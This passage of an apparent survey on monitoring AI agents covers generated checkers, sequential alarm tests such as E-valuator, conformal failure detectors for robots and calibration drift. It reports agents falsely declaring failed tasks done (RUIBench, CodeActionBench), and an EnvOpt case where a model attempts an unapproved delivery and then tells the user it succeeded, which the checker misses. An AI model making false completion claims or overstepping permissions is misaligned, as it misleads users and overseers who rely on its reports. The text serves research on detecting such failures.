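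Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers were the best overall, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. Used as an alarm, they would have a detection rate of about 95% and a false alarm rate of about 33%. If an agent succeeded on 80% of its tasks, 58% of the alarms would be false.

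Most of these false alarms come from checkers that reject everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers rejected every solution, valid or not, and produced 93% to 96% of the false rejections. Assuming a similar number of test solutions per task, the other checkers wrongly rejected only about 3% of valid work. A checker that rejects everything also catches every failure, which inflates the average detection rate. The checkers only output yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust. Testing each one on a single solution known to be correct would expose most of the checkers that reject everything.

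Yin, Chen and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers to find out why the agents that wrote them had missed the problem. Eight agents had tested their checkers only on solutions that the faulty rule allowed. One checker for a change to Django, the web framework, wrongly forbade edits to certain files. The agent's test solution passed because it changed a different file, and more tests of that kind would not have exposed the error.

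The other eight agents never saw their checker accept a complete valid solution. In one banking task, the checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query. The agent's own test failed for a different reason (it had used up its limit on running code), and it submitted the checker anyway. All eight agents admitted in their final message that they had not confirmed acceptance, so a user who read those messages would have been warned. The researchers chose these 16 cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

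Human-written checkers can also be wrong. Before the experiment, Yin, Chen and colleagues removed 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the benchmarks' materials. In 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### A full reward for a false claim

A generated checker can be too lenient when it covers too little. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent, also based on GPT-6 Astra, that builds practice tasks and checkers for training other models. One task was to deliver audio clips by a route the user had approved. In two recorded attempts, the trained model tried to deliver them without permission and the tool refused. The model apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips.

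In both attempts, the model later got permission, completed the delivery and earned the full reward. The checker examined the clips, the delivery receipt and the final state of the catalogue, but not the messages, so training on this reward would not favor the truthful reply. A divergence score based on the final outcome would also miss the false claim, because both attempts ended in success. This is a single case, and the paper doesn't report how often it happens.

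A checker that tests only the final state can also reward work the agent never did. In another task from the same agent, a model that took no action earned a reward of 0.2 because the starting data already included a record that counted towards the goal.

Huang and colleagues had a second agent review the checkers and send faulty ones back for repair. In a task about archiving files before deleting them, the first checker accepted an extra archive that the instructions forbade. The repaired checker compared all the files with the expected result and checked which actions the agent had taken and in what order.

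Adding rules about actions brings back the problem in VerifierBench, where a checker rejected valid work because of a list of permitted tools. Such rules also wouldn't have caught the false delivery claim, since the two attempts differed in what the model said. A separate check of each message against the log, like FaithDetector's check of coding reports, could catch such claims without restricting how the agent does the task.

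## Turning verifier scores into alarms with a bounded false alarm rate

A verifier that scores an agent's work after every step could warn of a failure in time to stop the run, but someone has to decide how low the score must fall before an alarm goes off. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes this decision for any verifier and keeps the false alarm rate below a level the user chooses.

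### Many chances to cross a threshold

Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 2% of successful runs at each check. If the checks were independent, 20 of them would flag 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of successful runs. Real scores are rarely independent from step to step, so the total depends on how much the errors overlap. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they flag the same runs, but 96% if they flag different ones.

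In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) compare repeated checking to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps testing until a result looks significant by chance. They prove that if the risk of a misleading result at each check stays above some fixed level, however small, such a result is certain to occur eventually.

A calibrated score doesn't limit false alarms either, even with a single check. Sadhuka and colleagues describe a verifier that gives 99% of runs a score of 0.005 and the rest a score of 0.5. Both scores match the true success rates. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 of the 99,000 with the low score succeed, as do 500 of the 1,000 with the high score. A user who wants a false alarm rate of at most 1% might flag every run that scores below 0.01, but that would flag 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

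Very few low-scoring runs succeed, but low scores are so common that these few make up half of all the successes.

### Success as the null hypothesis

Sadhuka and colleagues treat the decision to raise an alarm as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, and raising an alarm means rejecting it. The user chooses α, the largest share of successful runs that may trigger an alarm at any point before they end.

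The test uses the ratio

R = (likelihood of the scores so far in a failed run) / (likelihood of the same scores in a successful run)

If R is 6, the scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. Nobody knows these likelihoods, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure after seeing the scores equal the odds beforehand multiplied by R. Rearranging this gives

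R = [(1 − g) / g] × [b / (1 − b)]

where g is the classifier's estimate of the chance of success, given the scores so far, and b is the base rate.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks. After three steps with falling scores, the classifier estimates its chance of success at 20%. The odds of failure have risen from 0.4/0.6 to 0.8/0.2, so R = (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.4/0.6) = 6. If another low score reduces the estimate to 10%, R rises to (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.4/0.6) = 13.5.

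Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate logistic regression for each step, using only the runs that reached that step, so R also reflects a run's length. If 40% of all runs fail but 80% of the runs that reach step 10 fail, a run gets an R of 6 just for reaching step 10, even if its scores carry no information.

### Betting against the run

*Betting on Bets* (2026) describes statistics of this kind as the wealth of a skeptic in a betting game. For example, the skeptic might start with $1 and bet that the run will fail. For simplicity, suppose the verifier scores each step either low or high, independently of the other steps. Low scores make up 10% of scores in successful runs and 30% in failed ones.

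Each low score multiplies the gambler's money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the game is fair. In a failed run, it is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.78 = 1.44, so the money tends to grow. The ratio R is the gambler's current wealth. Statisticians call R a test martingale because it starts at 1, is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, stays the same on average from one step to the next.

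Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever reaches 1/α dollars in a fair game to at most α. Suppose α = 0.1 and the gambler quits on reaching $10. The gambler ends with $1 on average because the game is fair. If more than 10% of successful runs took the gambler to $10, the average would be more than $1, which is impossible.

An alarm at R = 10 would therefore go off in at most 10% of successful runs, however many steps they have. In the earlier example, the alarm would go off when R rose from 6 to 13.5. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same rule to decide when a model should stop reasoning.

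In runs that fail, the logarithm of the ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other statistic with the same bound on false alarms.

But Ville's inequality requires a fair game, and the game may be unfair if the ratio is estimated. Suppose low scores make up 15% of the scores in successful runs, but the payouts are still based on 10%. The average multiplier in a successful run rises to 1.11, and after 20 steps the gambler has about $8 on average, so reaching $10 is much weaker evidence of failure.

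A threshold of 1/α can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that when runs have a limited length, a lower threshold can sometimes still keep the false alarm rate at or below α, even with an exact ratio.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Sadhuka and colleagues avoid relying on an exact ratio by measuring how high R climbs in successful runs. They randomly split the calibration set in half and train the classifiers on one half. For each successful run in the other half, they calculate R after every step and record the highest value. A run sets off an alarm only if its highest R exceeds the threshold, so a threshold based on these maximums already accounts for repeated checks.

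The ideal threshold is the value that R exceeds in a share α of all successful runs. A limited sample can put it too low by chance, so the method sorts the n maxima from smallest to largest and uses the kth, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

P(X ≥ k) ≤ δ

Here X is the number of the n maxima that fall below the ideal threshold. It follows a binomial distribution with n independent draws, each with probability 1 − α. If the kth smallest maximum is below the threshold, then at least k of them are, and the method chooses k so that this happens with probability at most δ.

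With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set gives a threshold whose false alarm rate is at most α. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the false alarm rate is at most α + δ.

For a 10% target, Sadhuka and colleagues use α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. All n maxima fall below the ideal threshold with probability 0.91ⁿ, so even the largest is a safe choice only if 0.91ⁿ is 0.01 or less. This probability is 0.0108 with 48 successful runs and 0.0098 with 49, so the method needs at least 49. With exactly 49, the threshold is the largest maximum seen, and with 71 it can be the second largest. With fewer than 49, the method sets the threshold to infinity and the alarm never goes off.

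This caution makes the alarm miss more failures. If no two maxima are equal, a threshold set at the largest of 49 maxima has an average false alarm rate of 1 in 50, or 2%, although the user would have accepted 10%. With 500 successful runs, the average rises to about 6%.

Stricter targets need many more runs. The table uses the same nine-to-one split between α and δ. The last two columns estimate the total runs needed, including the half used to train the classifiers.

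| Target | Successful runs needed for the threshold | Total runs if 60% succeed | Total runs if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | about 160 | about 490 |
| 5% | 116 | about 390 | about 1,160 |
| 1% | 765 | about 2,550 | about 7,650 |

Thresholds and minimum sample sizes of this kind predate language models. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces them to Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that limits one kind of error while keeping the other as low as possible.

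### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three sets of math problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated their chance of success after each tool call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned in steps, and a process reward model scored them. The verifiers were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers calibrated on 20% of each dataset and tested on the rest, over 50 random splits.

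They compared E-valuator with four other alarms:

- The raw alarm flags a run when the verifier's score falls below α.
- The recalibrated alarm does the same after adjusting the scores to match past success rates.
- The raw score with a safe threshold uses the binomial procedure without the ratio.
- The Ville alarm uses the estimated ratio with a threshold of 1/α, and a randomly lowered threshold at the last step.

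E-valuator stayed within its target on all six datasets. The Ville alarm exceeded its target on four, most likely because of errors in the estimated ratio. The table gives the results on HotpotQA for four of the alarms, with a target of 40%.

| Alarm | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 60% | 84% |
| Ville | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a safe threshold | 12% | 36% |

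The last two rows make the ratio look more useful than it is. Both alarms use the same procedure to choose a threshold, which should give similar false alarm rates for any statistic, yet the rates were 31% and 12%. Tied scores probably caused the difference. Haiku's estimates are probably often the same few round numbers, so many runs would share the lowest score, and the procedure would have to leave them all unflagged.

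It is fairer to compare the raw score and E-valuator at the same false alarm rate. Under the bell-curve assumption used for earlier detectors, the two results for the raw score suggest that it would catch about 60% of failures at a false alarm rate of 31%. E-valuator caught 78% at that rate, so the ratio still helps considerably. The improvement could come from using all the earlier scores, the run's length, or both.

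Few users would accept false alarms on 31% of successful runs. Under the same assumption, E-valuator would catch about half the failures at a 10% false alarm rate.

### A single threshold can work as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether the ratio is necessary. Their alarm flags a run the first time the verifier's score falls below a single threshold, chosen from calibration data. In one version, they pick the highest threshold for which

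(successful calibration runs flagged + 1) / (successful calibration runs + 1) ≤ target

With 49 successful runs and a 10% target, this threshold may flag four of them, while E-valuator's may flag none. The looser threshold limits the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so a user with an unlucky set could get a rate above the target. A second, stricter version gives the same kind of guarantee as E-valuator.

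The test problems came from MATH, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them while a small Mistral model solved 26%. A newer process reward model scored the steps. The looser single threshold caught more wrong solutions than the stricter one, which caught about as many as E-valuator. Both thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a solution, earlier than E-valuator. With a threshold of 1/α, E-valuator exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model, which confirms that Ville's guarantee can fail in practice when the ratio is estimated.

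These results conflict with the original finding that a threshold on the raw score catches far fewer failures. The better verifier may explain the difference, because its scores are probably finer and more informative, so the ratio adds less. The speed comparison is also imperfect because it averages only over the failures each alarm caught. An alarm that also catches less obvious failures late in a run will look slower.

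E-valuator caught the largest number of successful attacks in conversations where people tried to get a model to produce harmful text, but the single thresholds did better on a second collection of harmful outputs. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of method. On the Mistral solutions, with a 30% target, alarms based on the process reward model caught over 90% of errors, while alarms based on Mistral's own token probabilities caught only about 50%.

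### Stopping runs to save computation

An alarm can save tokens by stopping runs that are likely to fail. Sadhuka and colleagues used E-valuator to stop some of Claude Sonnet 4's runs early on MATH. The agent used 84% of the original tokens, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which means it kept 86% of its correct answers.

This is barely better than skipping a random 16% of the problems, which would also use 84% of the tokens and would keep 84% of the correct answers. The raw, recalibrated and safe-threshold alarms did worse than random skipping, because they needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. They probably stopped most runs too late to save many tokens. On another dataset, E-valuator kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, a clearer improvement over the 80% that random skipping would keep.

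Many of the alarms on MATH went off after the first step, when the verifier had little of the attempt to score. It may therefore have been mostly detecting hard problems, as several earlier predictors did. Detecting hard problems is enough to save tokens. The method in *Conformal Thinking* (2026) stops a model's reasoning when the answer seems good enough or when the problem seems too hard to solve within the token budget.

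Ruan and colleagues saved much more on two simple interactive tasks, a crafting game and a simulated online shop. They used three open models with up to 7 billion parameters and trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict failure after each of the first six rounds. Each round had its own threshold. They searched 46,656 combinations of settings for the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a given share of the successful runs.

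With a target of keeping 90% of successes, this saved between 25% and 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and task. With a target of 95%, it saved between 14% and 45%. Checking at only one round instead of several saved less, between 3% and 40% at the 90% target.

These runs met their targets approximately, without a formal guarantee. To get one, an operator has to fix the thresholds before testing them on new successful runs. If the alarm stops none of 149 such runs, the operator can be 95% confident that it will let at least 98% of successful runs finish. Raising that share to 99% at the same confidence requires 299 runs. Any wrongly stopped run in the test increases the number needed.

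### Misses, precision and costs

A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that the alarm detects any failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user who cares more about misses can swap the two hypotheses and apply the same techniques. Schirmer and colleagues tested a limit on misses with their single threshold. The limit held, but a low miss rate came with a high false alarm rate, especially for Claude, probably because its few wrong solutions look more like correct ones.

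Precision isn't bounded either. With E-valuator's detection and false alarm rates on HotpotQA, 63% of flags would be correct for an agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks, but only 22% would be correct for one that succeeds on 90%.

The method also ignores costs. For a given base rate, R rises whenever the classifier's estimate g falls, so a threshold on R is also a threshold on g. With a base rate of 60%, R is above 10 when the estimated chance of success is below 13%. By the earlier cost formula, this cut-off is right for a reviewer only if a false alarm costs 6.7 times as much as a miss. At the prices used earlier, the reviewer should check every run with an estimate below 80%. A strict limit on false alarms makes more sense when an alarm stops the agent and destroys useful work.

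Cho and Sun apply the swapped test to systems that repeatedly write, score and revise an answer. Their null hypothesis is that the task is beyond the system. They collect wrong answers that scored well, and count a new score as evidence against the null hypothesis only if it is high compared with the scores of those answers. The evidence accumulates over revisions, and when the total reaches 1/α, the system rejects the null hypothesis and releases its current answer.

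This limits the chance of releasing an answer to a task the system can't solve, but a user wants to know what share of released answers are wrong. Suppose the system can't solve 40% of tasks, α is 0.1, and the system releases answers to 60% of the tasks it can solve. Out of 1,000 tasks, it releases up to 40 answers to unsolvable tasks and 360 to solvable ones, so up to 10% of the released answers are to tasks it can't solve. If it releases answers to only 20% of the solvable tasks, that share rises to up to 25% with the same α. Some answers to solvable tasks will also be wrong, because the system may release them too early.

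In a test on short programming tasks, Cho and Sun's rule released fewer wrong programs too early than rules based on confidence or on a stable score. It still released many of the programs that the system eventually got right.

### Changed conditions and longer runs

E-valuator's guarantee assumes that new successful runs resemble those in the calibration set. A new version of the agent, a different verifier or a different kind of task can violate this assumption by changing how high R rises in a successful run. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which trains early warnings for conversations and agents, notes that a new domain or agent may require refitting. A change only in the share of runs that succeed doesn't affect the guarantee, because the false alarm rate counts only successful runs.

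The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) makes the same point about its method for agents that search and use tools, where only complete runs need to be comparable. But repeated attempts at the same task are a problem, because eight attempts at one task contain less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. Ruan and colleagues therefore keep all attempts at a task on the same side of each split.

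Long runs are also a practical difficulty for E-valuator because it trains one classifier per step. A 500-step run would need 500 classifiers, and only the few longest calibration runs would provide data for training the last ones. For steps beyond the calibration runs, E-valuator reuses the last classifier it could train.

The early-warning monitor *PrefixGuard* avoids this problem by using a single recurrent network for all steps. A revised version of the paper tested it on websites, customer service and command-line work. With the threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, it caught an average of 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The 10% limit holds only on average over calibration sets. Two simpler monitors caught at least 81% of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended, too late to save much.

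*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting idea to coding runs of up to 500 steps. The agent, a small Ministral model, attempted the 300 software repairs in SWE-bench Lite. The researchers used 180 runs to learn seven rules about signs of trouble, such as tool errors and repeated failed actions. At each step the monitor records whether any rule applies.

These signs are common in successful runs too, so the monitor uses how often they appear as evidence. It multiplies an evidence score by 1.066 at each step where a rule applies and by 0.77 at each step where none does, and it stops the run when the score reaches 100. Even if a rule applied at every step, reaching 100 would take 73 steps. If rules apply at less than about 81% of steps, the score shrinks over time.

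On the other 120 tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failed runs and three of 22 successful ones, saving 34% of the tokens. The agent kept 86% of its successes, the same share as Sonnet kept on MATH, with about twice the token savings. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successes the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 35%. The learning runs contained 34 successes, too few for E-valuator to set any finite threshold at a 10% target false alarm rate.

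Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't require independent runs, but it does assume that new successes resemble old ones, new failures resemble old ones, and replacing some of the learning runs would seldom change the monitor's behaviour much. The agent solved only 18% of its tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms for a strong agent, which would have many more successes to interrupt.

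## Robot agents that claim completion, and thresholds that change during a run

An agent that controls a robot arm usually receives camera images after each movement, so it often has direct evidence of whether it has completed the task. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the results on 30 simulated tasks, such as standing dominoes in a line so that they topple onto a bell. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent attempted every task with 13 different sets of commands for moving the arm. An attempt ended when the agent declared the task done, gave up or reached a limit. A program then judged the outcome from the objects' recorded positions.

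The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 390 | 390 |
| Failed attempts | 117 | 110 |
| Failed attempts declared done | 96 (82.1%) | 78 (70.9%) |
| Share of all "done" claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |

Every successful attempt ended with the agent declaring the task done. Flagging every attempt that ended any other way would therefore raise no false alarms, but it would catch only 18% of Claude Code's failures and 29% of Codex's.

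The share of failures that an agent declares done can make an arrangement look worse even when it gives users fewer false claims. With three of the command sets, Claude Code failed 38 of 90 attempts when it made one movement at a time, and declared 27 of those failures done (71%). When it could write short programs that combined movements and checked the scene between them, it failed 22 of 90 attempts and declared 19 of those failures done (86%).

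### Failures visible in the final images

Bai and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra judge the agents' claims in a fresh context, using the task instructions and the last camera images the agent received before declaring the task done. On 23 of the tasks, it flagged 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and wrongly flagged 4.6% and 1.3% of their true ones. If one claim in four were false, 84% to 95% of its flags would be correct, and 6% to 9% of the claims it accepted would be false.

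The system automatically sent the agents new images after every reply that moved an arm, so they had the evidence that the judge used. The percentages are consistent with 47 false claims by each agent, of which the judge recognised 33 of Claude Code's and 38 of Codex's. Claude Code made 23 of those 33 claims without looking again, and Codex made 35 of those 38. Codex and the judge ran on the same model, so poor image recognition can't explain most of Codex's errors.

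Sometimes the agent's completion message mentioned the problem. In one domino attempt, Codex declared the task done but mentioned a fallen domino. The judge rejected the attempt because the fallen domino broke the chain.

In *SCOPER*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in ten models that directed a simulated household robot and had to judge the results from images alone. Between 30% and 55% of failed attempts ended because the agent stopped too soon. Telling agents whether their last action had succeeded raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points, at least three times the gain from telling them the true states of the objects in view. This suggests that the agents had more trouble judging their actions than recognising objects.

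Similar messages helped much less in RUIBench. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of each grasp and placement, but Claude Code's success rate stayed at 73.3% over 60 attempts. The agent made 14 false claims without the checks, 13 with them, and 15 when the system also retried failed actions. The checks were less reliable than Wei and colleagues' messages, agreeing with human labels on only 80% of placements. An agent can also fail the task after completing every grasp and placement, for example by spacing the dominoes too far apart.

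### Why a second reader does better here

Judges of customer-service transcripts did little better than chance, with AUROCs of at most 0.64. The robot judge probably did better partly because it saw images, which show the state of the task, while a transcript mostly shows what the agent requested and was told. Another likely reason is that the robot judge never read the agent's own account, which had misled other judges.

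Earlier results support both explanations. Removing the agent's last message from the service transcripts helped the judges only slightly, so the missing evidence was probably the larger problem there. But Lù and colleagues found that when a judge read a web agent's reasoning, also giving it a screenshot hardly improved its performance, so good evidence may not help much if the judge also sees the agent's account.

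GPT-6 Astra is also much newer than the models that judged the service transcripts, and the choice of tasks favoured it. Bai and colleagues left out one task that neither agent completed and six, such as playing a tune, in which the final images often don't show the outcome. They excluded those six because the judge rejected many true completions, so an operator who used it on every task would get more false alarms.

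No experiment seems to have tested these explanations against each other. A simple test would be to show one judge the same final images with and without the agent's closing message.

### Attempts that end before the agent reports

In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded admissions of failure as well as claims of success. Nine combinations of model and agent software each made 75 attempts with a simulated two-armed robot, three at each of 25 tasks. To finish an attempt, the agent had to submit a report and state whether it had succeeded. The table covers the failed attempts of the three strongest combinations.

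| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Failures reported, of all failures | 70.0% | 36.8% | 29.3% |
| Failures reported, where the agent made a claim | 82% | 52% | 52% |

The attempts without a claim all reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time before the agent could report. Counting them as failures the agent didn't admit makes Opus look less accurate in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own software. Among failures where the agent made a claim, Opus is equally accurate in both. Astra still does better, although the 82% comes from only 17 attempts.

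Missing reports can also make an agent look more honest than it is. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success once in 75 attempts, but it made only five claims in all.

The absence of a success claim is useful evidence of failure for an alarm. In the three strongest combinations, 32 of the 36 attempts that ended without a claim of success failed. Flagging every attempt that ended without one would catch 85% of Astra's failures and wrongly flag 2% of its successes. For Opus, it would catch 66% of failures and wrongly flag 3% of successes in the benchmark's own software. In Claude Code, it would catch 73% of Opus's failures and wrongly flag 12% of its successes.

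Astra running in Codex claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts here, compared with 71% in RUIBench. The way the agents had to report may explain much of the difference. In RUIBench, an agent that had finished working could either declare the task done or give up, and Codex sometimes chose "done" while describing a fault. It might have answered "no" in those cases if asked directly whether it had succeeded. This explanation is only plausible, because the tasks and tools also differed, but developers could easily ask the question directly.

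### Scoring a robot's behaviour at each moment

A final judgement comes too late if the robot has already dropped something. Many robots also make no claims, because they run on a policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions directly into short sequences of movements. An alarm for such a robot needs a score it can update throughout the run.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to turn the observations from those runs into numbers that follow a standard bell curve. An unfamiliar observation, such as a part slipping from the gripper, tends to produce numbers far from zero, which raises the score, the sum of their squares.

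*SAFE* (2025) instead uses the policy's activations and learns from both successful and failed runs. It covers vision-language-action models, which are policies that also follow written instructions. In the simpler of its two versions, a small network gives each time step a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total of these values.

A running total shows why a fixed limit works badly. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 per step in a successful run, reaching 10 after 100 steps. Another run goes wrong at step 10, and its score then rises by 0.5 per step.

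| Limit | Alarm in the failing run | Alarm in the successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 12 | Step 33 | None |
| Fixed at 3 | Step 15 | Step 31 |
| 2 above the usual score at that step | Step 16 | None |

The high fixed limit lets the failing run continue for another 23 steps, during which it could do damage, and the low one stops a run that would have succeeded. The moving limit catches the failure almost as early as the low limit, without stopping the successful run.

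### Fitting the moving limit

Both methods set the moving limit by conformal prediction, a way of setting limits from past examples without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. FAIL-Detect does this in four steps:

1. Divide a collection of successful runs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to calculate the average score at each moment, μ(t), and the usual size of departures from it, s(t), leaving out the most extreme runs.
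3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value that (score − μ(t)) / s(t) reaches at any moment.
4. Choose h so that only a share α of these largest values exceed it, and set the limit at μ(t) + h × s(t).

In the example, μ(t) is 0.1t. If s(t) is 1 throughout and h is 2, the limit is 0.1t + 2.

Suppose the second group contains 19 runs and h is the highest of their values. If a new successful run is comparable to these, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new run crosses the limit with a probability of at most 1 in 20, or 5%. Like the sequential test on verifier scores, this method scores each run by its worst moment, so the 5% covers the whole run. This bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

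Xu and colleagues used a target false alarm rate of 5% throughout, which needs at least 19 runs in the second group. Their simulations had plenty, but the groups for the real robot contained only 12 to 23. With 12 runs, even the highest value guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

### What the moving limit gains

Xu and colleagues tested the moving limit separately by adding it to STAC, an earlier detector that measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree. In a simulated task of putting a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average. STAC raised its alarm at step 352 on average with its fixed limit, and at step 119 with the moving one.

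The moving limit gave earlier alarms in all eight settings tested. A weighted average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm improved in five settings but got worse in three. The alarm times seem to include false alarms, so some of the speedup may come from stopping successful runs.

FAIL-Detect's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The best score in each setting reached about 76% on average in simulation and 74% on real robots. If the false alarm rate were exactly 5%, these averages would mean detecting 57% and 53% of failures. These figures are somewhat optimistic because nobody knows in advance which score will do best in a new setting.

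False alarms rose sharply when conditions changed on the real robot. The researchers calibrated the detectors on ordinary runs, then gave the robot a crumpled towel to fold, or a green one when the training data had only white and grey towels. Most of the detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and might deserve to count as failures. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an operator would have to collect those runs first. In simulation, the old thresholds still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres.

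### Tasks that the detector has never seen

A general-purpose robot will often receive new tasks, so the SAFE researchers trained and calibrated their detector on some tasks and tested it on others. In simulation, the running-total version had an average AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Scores based on token probabilities did worse, at 0.62 or below.

On one of the simulated benchmarks, each test used a single unseen task for each robot, and the detector's AUROC was 0.85. The detector must therefore have picked up differences between attempts at the same task, whereas several earlier failure predictors may have relied on telling hard tasks from easy ones.

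In another benchmark, the simulator stopped successful runs as soon as they finished but let failed ones continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would have looked perfect. The researchers therefore compared all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run.

The detectors did much worse on a real robot arm, where none had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks. The paper's explanation is that the 13 real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Under the bell-curve assumption used for earlier detectors, an alarm with a 10% false alarm rate would catch about 42% of failures at an AUROC of 0.78, the average in simulation, but only about 22% at 0.64. If the robot succeeded in 90% of its runs, about one in five alarms would be correct at an AUROC of 0.64.

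The actual false alarm rate also exceeded the chosen α on three of the five benchmarks, probably because successful runs of a new task differed from the calibration runs. The SAFE researchers kept the method as a principled way to set the limit, and argued that a missed failure can do far more harm than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a robot near people, but frequent false alarms would keep the robot from getting much done.

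*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage to reduce false alarms. When a score crosses its conformal limit, a vision-language model checks whether the unusual event threatens the task, and cancels the alarm if the event is a harmless change to the scene. The filter can only cancel alarms, so it can't raise the false alarm rate, but it will miss failures that it mistakes for harmless changes.

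Most of these tests give one label to a whole run, so an alarm in the first second counts as correct even if the robot drops the object a minute later. *FailureSpot* (2026) keeps SAFE's changing threshold but also scores the detector at each moment, using the time the failure began. That time can be hard to determine. The people who labelled SAFE's recordings found that a frozen robot sometimes recovered, and that a robot which kept missing its grasp had no obvious moment of failure.

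## Watching a stream of tasks for a loss of calibration

The alarms described so far check one run at a time, and most depend on scores or thresholds fitted to past runs. A well-calibrated agent may become miscalibrated after a model update or a change in its tasks, and a single run can't reveal that loss of calibration.

Updating a model can throw off its calibration. In one experiment, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced a small language model with an even smaller one. With calibration data from the old model, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Fresh data from the new model kept it at 9.9%. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) also found that trained confidence estimators rely partly on features specific to one version of a model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the reports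 on major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, so users can't simply look up how well a new version is calibrated.

### Why a daily test misleads

A team could test every day whether the agent's recent results match its confidence, but false alarms add up over days as they do over repeated checks within a run. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and one is practically certain within a year.

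Tests on overlapping data have the same problem. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined a common method of monitoring an AI judge, which is to repeat a test at the 5% level on a rolling window whenever a new score arrives. In streams where nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another.

Heinrichs (2023) points out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* that with enough data, a test will detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.9%, which is rarely worth the cost of retraining. Heinrichs therefore sets a tolerance in advance and raises an alarm only for larger changes.

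### A running total of confidence minus outcome

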